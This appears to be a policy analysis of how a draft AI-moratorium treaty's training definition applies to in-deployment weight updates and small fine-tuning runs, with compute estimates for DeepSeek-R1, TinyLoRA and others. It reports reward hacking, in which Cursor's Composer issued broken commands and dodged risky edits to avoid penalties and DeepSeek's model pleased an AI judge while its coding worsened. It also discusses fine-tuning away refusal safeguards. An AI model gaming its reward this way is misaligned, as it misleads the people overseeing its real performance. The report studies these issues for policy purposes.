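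On the other hand, the hypernetwork creates new parameters, and its developers built it to imitate the result of training. A drafter could argue that running a learned substitute for training is one of the "other learning methods". The comparison with a prompt also has limits, because *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) generates adapters from points between the representations of different documents, and no written text corresponds to such an adapter. The reading that excludes generation is probably more natural, since "optimizes" describes what a computation does and not how useful its output is, but a provider shouldn't have to rely on that reading.

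If generating an adapter does not count as training, a provider that finished training a hypernetwork before the agreement took effect could keep producing new adapters indefinitely without conducting a training run. This would also be hard to detect from the amount of computation used. For the example model, reading an 8,000-token document takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP whether the purpose is to answer a question or to generate an adapter, and the hypernetwork itself adds much less than that.

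*vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. It points out that users can store and edit such adapters as natural language and turn them into weights only when needed, so an inspector searching the disks might find only notes. A separate adapter for every incoming document soon takes up too much space, so *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) merges the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents and generates one adapter of fixed rank from the mixture. A model could accumulate material from many documents this way, again with no gradient step after the hypernetwork is finished.

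### Weights that change while a model reads

In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on the text a user gives it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply this to long documents. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain anything earlier, it treats the document as training data, predicting each token and updating some of its weights after every 1,000 tokens:

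W_new = W_old − η × (average gradient of the prediction loss over the batch)

where η sets the size of the step. The update changes only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. (MLP layers process each token separately, while attention layers combine information across tokens.) Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The initial training rehearses the whole procedure, so the developer chooses starting weights that will work well after the updates.

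With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer that can access all the earlier text, and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at recalling details: it retrieved a number hidden in a text of that length in 5 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the standard model.

The model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so the changes to its weights disappear at the end of the text and affect only the person whose document it read. The developer could choose instead to save the updated weights for the user's next visit, which would make the method a form of per-user training.

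The definition clearly covers test-time training, since the method optimizes parameters by gradient descent. Processing a long document would start a training run, and so would generating a long answer, because the model also takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens it generates. These runs would use little compute. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a backward pass through a quarter of the network adds at most about 1, so a document of 128,000 tokens would take roughly 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP on a model the size of the example. Article IV would not require approval for runs this small, but a site barred from all training could not serve such a model.

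The wording becomes harder to apply to a family of architectures that developers already treat as ordinary inference. Tandon and colleagues explain the connection through an earlier form of test-time training. A layer turns each token into a key k and a value v, and keeps a small matrix W that should produce v when given k. The error is ‖Wk − v‖². One gradient step on it gives

W_new = W_old − 2η(W_old k − v)kᵀ

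This is the update rule of DeltaNet, a type of layer that stores a running summary of the text in a matrix of fixed size. If the layer always calculates the gradient at its initial matrix instead of the current one, the result is linear attention, another common design. Engineers usually call W a "hidden state" and don't describe updating it as training. But each update is a gradient step, and W fits the draft's description of parameters because it specifies how information passes through the network. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a version of DeltaNet at large scale. Under a literal reading of the draft, serving that model would consist of a very large number of tiny training runs.

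In *Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper from Google, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues describe a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In this view, a standard transformer is an extreme case, because attention adapts to every token and the MLP layers never change after training. Their architecture, Hope, adds intermediate speeds. The more slowly a part of it changes, the longer that part keeps information. They argue that pre-training is itself a form of in-context learning, with the entire dataset as the context, and they advocate designs without separate training and test phases.

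This theory may or may not prove fruitful, but it would make a treaty harder to write. If Behrouz and colleagues are right, there is no natural mathematical boundary between reading and training. Drafters would need a practical test, such as whether anything the model has learned persists after the session. By that test, running Hope would count as training whenever its slow parts carried information over to the next user or the next day. Titans, an earlier Google design, would raise the same question on a smaller scale, because only a small memory module updates its weights during use while the main model stays frozen.

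### Reinforcement learning from user traffic

Cursor makes a code editor with AI features and learns from how users respond to them. One feature, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Each acceptance or rejection can serve as a training signal. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025).

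They give a simplified version of the reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets 0 for staying silent. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. The model therefore learns when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. Cursor's resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

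The method needs fresh data, because the calculation is only valid for answers from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect data on how they respond. In September 2025 one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast this with other providers, most of which released a new model every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it. In a comparison between groups of users, the updated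 model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

The model also learned unwanted ways to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. When users all share each checkpoint, such faults reach many people at once, although having many users also makes the faults easier to notice.

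The draft clearly covers these updates because its definition names reinforcement learning. The updates persist in a new version of the model, which all its users receive. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would make the change private to one customer.

The definition is less clear about which computation to count. Unlike the model in a reinforcement fine-tuning job, Cursor's model generates its text for paying users, who would have requested it anyway. A provider could reasonably leave that generation out of the run's FLOP total, but a regulator could reply that the generated text is also the training data. Generation and training could also happen at different sites. An inference cluster could serve the model, record users' reactions and load a new checkpoint every five hours without conducting a training run, while another cluster did all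 the training.

A single cycle may also use fairly little compute. If a provider trained the example model on 5 billion tokens per cycle, each cycle would take about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold. The total would reach the threshold after about nine cycles, or just under two days. Small teams can use the technique too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code completion, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds.

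### Whether deployed models need new weights

People who work on AI disagree about whether deployed systems need any of these weight updates to learn a job, or whether stored text is enough. If stored text is enough, customers would lose little from a ban on weight updates during use, but the ban would also do little to stop deployed systems from improving. Both effects would be larger if systems can learn a job only by changing their weights.

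*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, presents the case for relying on context and then argues against it. The argument is that training is inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at that. New employees may need six months to become productive, but a large enough context window could hold a record of those six months. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, likewise told readers that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that models would transform society even without continual learning.

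*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* replies that a cache that grows with every experience cannot scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalize. It also argues that current training works best where a developer can run thousands of identical attempts in a simulator. Nobody can do that with an election campaign or a new business, so a model would have to learn such work from scarce real-world experience. The essay puts inference at 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computation and calls it wasteful that so little of that computation improves the model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle.

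The experiments support parts of both positions. Keeping text in the context window works better for exact recall, provided the text fits. Tandon and colleagues' model lost most details of a long text, and models using generated adapters performed worse than a model that could see the passage. Weight updates used fewer computing resources and worked better on texts too long for the window. None of these tests measured whether a system learned a job over several months, which is the main question in dispute.

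Cursor offers the best evidence from a real product, but its gains came from pooling many users' reactions, not from adapting to one user. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches, and one person's corrections would provide far less data. This evidence supports shared updates more than adapters trained on a single user's feedback. A moratorium that allowed only private adapters might therefore exclude the form of learning with the strongest commercial record. Notes may be enough for learning one user's preferences, although some expertise is hard to put into words.

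In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Papers from October and November 2026 still describe weight updates during use as experimental.

Generated adapters, SEAL, test-time training and Hope appear to be research systems so far, and the experiments described here used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Long context, saved notes and retrieval are standard in commercial products. Cursor's reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a deployed model whose weights change continually because of use. Some large models already use DeltaNet-style layers.

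### How the draft's definition applies

The last column of the table shows whether each method counts as a training run under the draft's definition. A "yes" could keep the activity off an inference cluster, but it does not mean that the draft prohibits the activity, since runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

| Method | What persists after the session | Who receives the change | Is it a training run? |
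|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Nothing, once the provider deletes the cache | One user | No |
| Saved notes and retrieval | Stored text | One user or organization | No |
| Adapter trained per user, including SEAL | An adapter | Usually one user | Yes |
| Training a hypernetwork | The hypernetwork | Everyone for whom it later generates adapters | Yes |
| Generating an adapter with a finished hypernetwork | An adapter, or only the text needed to generate it again | Usually one user | **Unclear:** new parameters, but no optimization at the time of use |
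| Merging generated adapters through the hypernetwork | One combined adapter | One user or many | **Unclear:** same problem, with material from many documents |
| Test-time training by gradient steps | Nothing if the weights reset, otherwise changed weights | One user, unless the provider shares the weights | Yes, even if the weights reset |
| DeltaNet and linear attention layers | Nothing, once the provider deletes the hidden state | One user | **Unclear:** equivalent to gradient steps, but normally called inference |
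| Hope, with parts that learn at different speeds | Changes in the slower parts, if the provider keeps them | Depends on how the provider serves the model | **Unclear** for the fast parts, yes for gradient updates to lasting weights |
| Reinforcement learning from user traffic | A new checkpoint | All users of the model, or one organization | Yes, but **unclear** whether the users' own requests count toward its FLOP |

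## How much capability a small update can add

Most of the updates described so far would use a tiny fraction of the compute at which the draft agreement requires approval. Allowing them without approval is safe only if a small run can't produce the kind of improvement the moratorium is supposed to prevent. The published experiments don't fully support that assumption. Small updates have produced very large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and one of the largest gains came from a run that the draft would probably have allowed. There is much less evidence of comparable gains in general ability.

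### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much developers can improve a model after its initial training. They used published results for 14 techniques rather than running new experiments. For each technique, they estimated the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same score without the technique.

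Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent of the compute of the model's original training. Toolformer then outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that, on those tests, the fine-tuning helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

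Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 1 percent is 3 × 10^22, which is above the Monitored Threshold but well below the post-training limit of 10^23. A run using 0.1 percent of the original compute, as Toolformer's did, would need no approval.

Changed weights account for only part of these gains. Toolformer had a calculator, which helps with arithmetic regardless of the model's weights. Some techniques did about as well without training. Showing a model a few solved examples helped as much as increasing compute more than 26 times on one benchmark, and asking it to think step by step helped as much as increasing compute more than 9 times on many benchmarks.

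The gains also varied between tests. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on tests of instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it didn't raise scores on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they leave open how much the techniques can add when combined. Commercial models in late 2026 already follow instructions and use tools, so a provider couldn't get those gains again.

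### DeepSeek-R1 and the post-training limit

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured a much larger effect directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters like the example model, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone to make a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct results in the right format. The training method, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same question:

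A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The model saw no examples of good reasoning.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. R1-Zero also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level science questions. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its work. It was weaker at writing and open-ended questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek fixed much of this in the released model, R1, by adding supervised examples and a second round of reinforcement learning.

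DeepSeek published the chip time for this work but not the FLOP. The chips were H800s. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* says these can do 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and estimates that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training achieved about 23 percent of that speed. The figures in the last column of this table are calculated by assuming the same 23 percent for the later stages.

| Stage | H800 hours | FLOP at 23 percent of peak speed |
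|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Creating supervised data | 5,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Total | 147,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

On these figures, R1-Zero would have exceeded the post-training limit by about a quarter, while the run that produced R1 would have used half of the limit. But 23 percent of peak speed is probably too high an estimate for reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because it spends much of its time generating text one token at a time. If R1-Zero's training ran at less than about 18 percent of peak speed, it stayed below the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

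Counting tokens also points to a lower total. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, which makes 5.3 million answers. Like the recipe described earlier, this one includes generation, a frozen reference model and one update, so it should use a similar 10 or so FLOP per parameter per token, or about 370 billion FLOP per token for this model. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If every answer had run to the maximum length, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after that, the total would have been 7.8 × 10^22. Attention would add to both figures, especially at the longest lengths.

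The run would therefore probably have been legal under the draft, although it would have needed approval. It used somewhere between 0.7 and 4 percent of the compute used to train the base model. The result is evidence against choosing a threshold of 10^23 FLOP on the assumption that post-training at that scale makes only minor improvements to a model.

Besides compute, the training required hard questions and a reliable way of checking the answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The run passed 1.6 times through its training set, which implies about 208,000 different questions. When DeepSeek used another AI model to judge how helpful the answers were, the trained model learned to score well with the judge while its programming got worse. The company considers it an open problem to scale the method up for tasks, such as writing, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

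### A thousand examples

Supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset can produce a strong reasoning model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult, diverse and high-quality questions with written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on this set. The resulting model scored up to 27 percent higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

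The training used very little compute. Ten passes over 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, a deliberately high assumption, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP on a model with 32 billion parameters, or a five-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold.

Some of the result came from a technique used at inference. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers could add "Wait" to its output, and it would continue and often correct a mistake. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50 to 57 percent without changing any weights, so a ban on training would not affect the technique.

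The reasoning in the 1,000 examples also came from a model that someone else had trained with a great deal of computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the project used reasoning from Google's Gemini, and that a later version used DeepSeek-R1 instead. Under a moratorium, frontier models would still be available, and anyone could save their answers as training data. The FLOP count for the fine-tuning job would not include the computation used to train the frontier model. A weaker model could catch up this way with little additional compute, but it is less clear that the best existing model could improve in the same way, since no stronger model would be available to write its examples.

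### When an adapter is enough

Experiments by Thinking Machines suggest that allowing adapters but forbidding full fine-tuning would often do little to limit such gains. The company trained LoRA adapters of ranks between 1 and 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and compared them with full fine-tuning, choosing the best learning rate for each. In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as well as full fine-tuning. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept learning after they had used up their capacity, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

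In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The main test trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Alibaba had trained the Qwen models on data meant to improve their mathematics, which would have made the effect of reinforcement learning harder to isolate. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B gave the same result on harder problems, and the adapted models learned to backtrack and check their work as the fully fine-tuned ones did.

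The explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies less information per token than supervised training. A supervised example gives the model information about every token, roughly 1 bit each for ordinary text. In the usual forms of reinforcement learning, the model receives one reward for a whole answer, which provides about 1 bit even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. The 320,000 answers in one of these experiments therefore supplied at most about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights to store them in. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's result too, though it has not tested this on DeepSeek's model.

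By the same reasoning, adapter size does limit how much text an adapter can memorize. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights could memorize about 6 million tokens of text, and a rank-256 adapter with 700 million weights could memorize about 1.4 billion. These estimates are approximate, because the 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and a model can learn something useful from a text without memorizing it. Still, a cap on rank would do more to stop a customer from loading a large library into a model than to stop a developer from improving its reasoning.

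### Thirteen trained weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by splitting each weight matrix W into its main directions, using a standard factorization, UΣVᵀ. It then changes how the model combines those directions:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁ to Pₙ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many layers can share. The best-known result came from training 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

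According to the paper's main text, training those 13 weights raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76 to 91 percent. The paper's results table shows a much smaller gain for the same model, from 88.2 to 91.8 percent, and lists the 76 percent figure under a smaller model. The table's baselines come from a different paper, which may explain part of the disagreement. The harder tests are safer to rely on. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 percent with 13 trained weights and to 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning. The 13-weight update therefore delivered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and a 196-weight update delivered 87 percent of it.

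Updates this small worked well only with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, training 13 weights on example solutions gave a score of 83 percent, compared with 91 percent for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store everything in an example, including irrelevant details of wording, while a reward indicates which information is relevant. The base model also mattered. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models for similar performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have been pre-trained on similar problems, which would make it unusually easy to improve.

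Larger models needed fewer trained weights to get close to the result of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues think models with a trillion parameters might be trainable for many tasks by changing just a handful of weights. This is an extrapolation, because they tested only mathematics, on models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

The next table compares the main experiments. The FLOP figures are calculated from the published numbers of examples and answers, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer for Thinking Machines.

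| Study | Base model | Method | Compute | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, in Davidson and colleagues | 6.7 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning to use tools | About 0.1% of original training | Facts, mathematics, dates | Beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times the compute |
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 37 billion active | Reinforcement learning, all weights | 2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | AIME 2024 | 15.6% to 77.9% |
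| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Under 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Competition mathematics | Up to 27% above o1-preview |
| Thinking Machines | Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapter | About 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Two sets of mathematics problems | Equal to full fine-tuning |
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, 13 trained weights | Under 7 × 10^19 FLOP | Average of six mathematics tests | 40.3% to 50.1% |

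Four of the five rows cover only mathematics, and the Toolformer row also covers facts and dates. Researchers use mathematics because a program can check the answers, so they have largely not measured how equally small runs affect planning, persuasion or original research.

### Evidence that fine-tuning adds little

Before these results, the usual view was that fine-tuning adjusts a model without making it generally more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites two studies of models' internal workings. Samyak Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and usually adds a small transformation on top of them. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism a model already had for keeping track of objects described in a text.

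Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate how much fine-tuning it would take to produce a detectable general improvement. They use the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which relates training compute to the error a model makes in predicting text. That error varies by about 1 percent between otherwise similar runs, so they look for a fall of 2 percent, which requires 14.4 percent more compute:

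0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

They round this up to 15 percent and propose that regulators ignore fine-tuning below that level.

By this measure, the draft's limits look very cautious. Fifteen percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the post-training limit. The same formula implies that 10^23 FLOP of further training would lower the model's error by only about half a percent. The effect would be smaller for models trained with more compute.

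But the calculation applies to continued training on general text, which is rarely how people fine-tune a model. Training R1-Zero took at most about 4 percent of its base model's compute, an amount the proposed rule would ignore, and its score on AIME rose fivefold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one exception, a technique called UL2R that greatly improved performance on a range of tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Their rule is a reasonable guide to how much compute would amount to retraining a model, but not to how much would make it better at a particular task.

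The later stages of R1's own training provide stronger evidence for limits. After the first main round of reinforcement learning on reasoning, an intermediate version scored 74.0 percent on AIME. Further supervised training raised this to 78.1 percent, and another round of reinforcement learning raised it only to 79.8 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the small gain in that last round to the amount of reasoning training the model had already received. The same round raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it answers ordinary requests, from 62.1 to 87.6 percent, because it was the first round to reward helpfulness.

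A moratorium would mostly apply to models that developers had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Customers could not repeat R1-Zero's jump on such a model, because R1-Zero started from a base model with no reinforcement learning. The remaining gains that take little compute would be in subjects the developer had neglected or where someone found a new way to check answers. But anyone could still start from a base model, as DeepSeek did, by using an older one with public weights.

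### Drawing out an ability and adding one

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Morris and colleagues cite 2025 work by Neel Rajani and others, which found that reinforcement learning generally amplifies what the base model can already do. The result from Morris and colleagues fits this view, because 13 numbers can hardly contain instructions for solving mathematics problems. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment with 1,000 examples, calling reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights".

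The mathematics of GRPO is another reason to think so. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning can therefore start only with problems that the model sometimes solves.

That doesn't prove training can never go further, because a model that improves on easier problems may begin to solve some harder ones, which then become useful for training. DeepSeek's run was long enough for this to be plausible. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics benchmark, R1-Zero improved from about 55 to 90 percent. The habit of stopping to reconsider, which the researchers tracked by counting the word "wait", was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. A study that stopped after a few hundred steps would have missed it. *DeepSeek-R1*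 allows for both views, since it sets out to find "novel reasoning capabilities" and concludes that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential".

One way to test whether training added a new ability is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it had a 15.6 percent chance of solving any AIME problem on each attempt, nine attempts would include a correct answer 78 percent of the time, which equals R1-Zero's score with one attempt. In reality, its chances would differ between problems and might be close to zero on some. If the trained model solved problems that the untrained model failed in hundreds of attempts, that would suggest a new ability. The test would still be imperfect, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a model with enough attempts will guess some of them.

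For most regulatory purposes, it doesn't matter which side is right. For a user with one attempt and no way to check the answer, the model is right 16 percent of the time before training and 78 percent after. The moratorium's proponents worry about what a model can do when someone runs it, and a dormant ability that nobody can reliably use poses little threat.

Reliability is especially important for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so 82 percent of the time. An update could make the model that much more reliable without teaching it anything new, and turn a system that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone.

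The distinction does help in two situations. If training only draws out existing abilities, the base model sets a ceiling on what any number of small updates can achieve. Regulators could try to estimate that ceiling before the moratorium began by testing the model with many attempts and the best available prompts. The distinction also affects how much a ban on updates would accomplish. Where answers are easy to check, an operator can get much of the benefit of training through inference alone, by generating nine answers and keeping the correct one, so a ban would make the ability more expensive to use without removing it. Repeated attempts help much less where answers are hard to check. Training is worth more in those cases, but it is also harder to do because it needs a reliable reward.

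### Loss of safeguards

Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and further training can undo this, so that the model answers using knowledge it already had. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that fine-tuning a public model "could compromise inherent safety protections", but it doesn't report an experiment on this.

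This changes the model's behavior rather than its knowledge, so it probably takes very little training. A FLOP limit low enough to prevent it would also prohibit almost all fine-tuning. A provider can address it more directly by screening the training file and testing the finished model before serving it, as OpenAI does. These measures make sense with or without a moratorium, but they don't work for public weights, which users can fine-tune on their own hardware.

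A treaty against superintelligence is a poor tool for preventing people from removing a model's refusals. Removing them from a 2025 model causes harm if someone then uses it to build a weapon, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to a system that could escape human control. Combining the two concerns in one rule could also make models less safe. DeepSeek built R1's safeguards partly through reinforcement learning, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. A rule that prohibited all post-training would stop a provider from using this method to fix a weakness that users discovered after the moratorium began.

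*DeepSeek-R1* notes that when users trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, its better reasoning makes the resulting plans more practical. Losing the safeguards therefore matters more in a capable model, and improving a model's reasoning is worse when it has no safeguards.

In testing, a moratorium authority could also mistake a lost safeguard for a forbidden gain in capability. Suppose it measures a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry before and after a customer's fine-tuning job, and the score rises from 20 to 60 percent. The job may have taught the model chemistry, or it may have stopped the model from refusing questions it could already answer. To tell these apart, testers need a version of the base model that doesn't refuse, or at least a separate count of refusals.

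### What FLOP, weights and data predict

The FLOP used in training predicts fairly well how much a model gains from more general text, and a run of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP on such text would barely improve a frontier model. FLOP is a poor predictor of gains on a particular kind of task. Runs below 10^20 FLOP produced large improvements in mathematics, and an exemption for runs below the Monitored Threshold would allow at least a hundred times as much compute as those runs used. A FLOP limit does restrict how many answers a model can generate and learn from in reinforcement learning, which matters for long runs like R1-Zero's. To rule out a repeat of that run, an authority would need a limit closer to 10^22 than to 10^23 FLOP.

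The number of trained weights predicts how much new text a model can memorize, but it is almost no help in predicting how much reinforcement learning can improve the model's reasoning. Larger models also seem to need fewer trained weights for a given improvement. Drafters would have to specify whether a limit applied to the weights trained or the weights changed, because TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, but merging them into the model can change billions of weights, nearly the whole model.

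**The amount of data** predicts how many facts a supervised run could add, since a model can't memorize what isn't in the file. It doesn't predict gains in skill, for which 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning worked, under certain settings, with a single training example. The data's source and type are more useful to know, because reasoning written by a stronger model can pass on some of that model's skill, and a set of hard problems with a reliable grader lets a model improve by practice.

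None of the three measures accounts for the model's starting point, which seems to matter most. The same run can greatly improve a base model that has never had reinforcement learning and do little for a model that has already had a lot of it. To find out what an update added, an authority will have to test the model before and after, including on tasks the customer didn't mention.

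## Choosing a rule for inference clusters

No simple measure of an update's size predicts how much it will improve a model, but a drafter still has to tell the operators of inference clusters which updates they may make. Five rules cover most of the plausible choices:

- Under a total freeze, nobody changes the weights of a model in service.
- Under an approved list, an authority permits updates for certain purposes or by certain methods.
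- Under a private-adapter rule, a provider may train adapters for individual customers but may not change the base model.
- Under a compute allowance, any update is legal if its training stays below a set number of FLOP.
- Under a separate-site rule, inference clusters do no training. Providers fine-tune at other declared sites and send the results back.

Scher and colleagues include both the allowance and the approved list in Article IV of their draft, but for training in general, not specifically for inference clusters. Their Article VII contains part of a separate-site rule, since it lets the CTB slow the connections between chips to keep training off clusters that serve models. No proposal seems to add the other part, separate sites for fine-tuning. The total freeze and the private-adapter rule also appear to lack published advocates, but they are useful comparisons.

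*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, and five would restrict the bandwidth or delay of connections between chips. None of its policy categories covers fine-tuning on a cluster that serves models.

### Four requests

Four requests to the operator of the example site show how the rules differ. The FLOP figures are calculated for the site's model with 37 billion active parameters, and the job sizes are assumptions.

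- A hospital wants an adapter trained on 10 million tokens of its clinical notes, so that the model writes summaries in the hospital's format. This takes about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.
- The provider discovers a phrasing that gets dangerous instructions out of the model, and wants to train this fault out of the version that everyone uses. Reinforcement learning on 106,000 prompts, the size of DeepSeek's safety dataset, would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP with 16 answers of 1,000 tokens to each prompt.
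- A personal assistant trains an adapter for each user every night, on 100,000 tokens of that user's text. This takes about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP per user, or 1.5 × 10^22 for a million users.
- The provider's engineers want to improve the model through reinforcement learning on general coding tasks, using 500,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. This takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

Supporters of a moratorium would presumably want to allow the hospital's adapter and the safety patch. They would want to stop the coding run, because a model that codes better could help build better AI. They might disagree about the assistant.

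| Rule | Hospital adapter | Safety patch | Nightly assistant | Coding run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total freeze | No | No | No, but it can store notes | No |
| Approved list | Yes, if the list includes medical uses | Only if the list includes safety repairs | Depends on the list | No, unless the list covers only methods |
| Private adapters | Yes | No, because every user would receive it | Yes | Yes, as one customer's adapter |
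| Allowance of 10^22 FLOP per run | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each user's adapter is a separate run | Yes |
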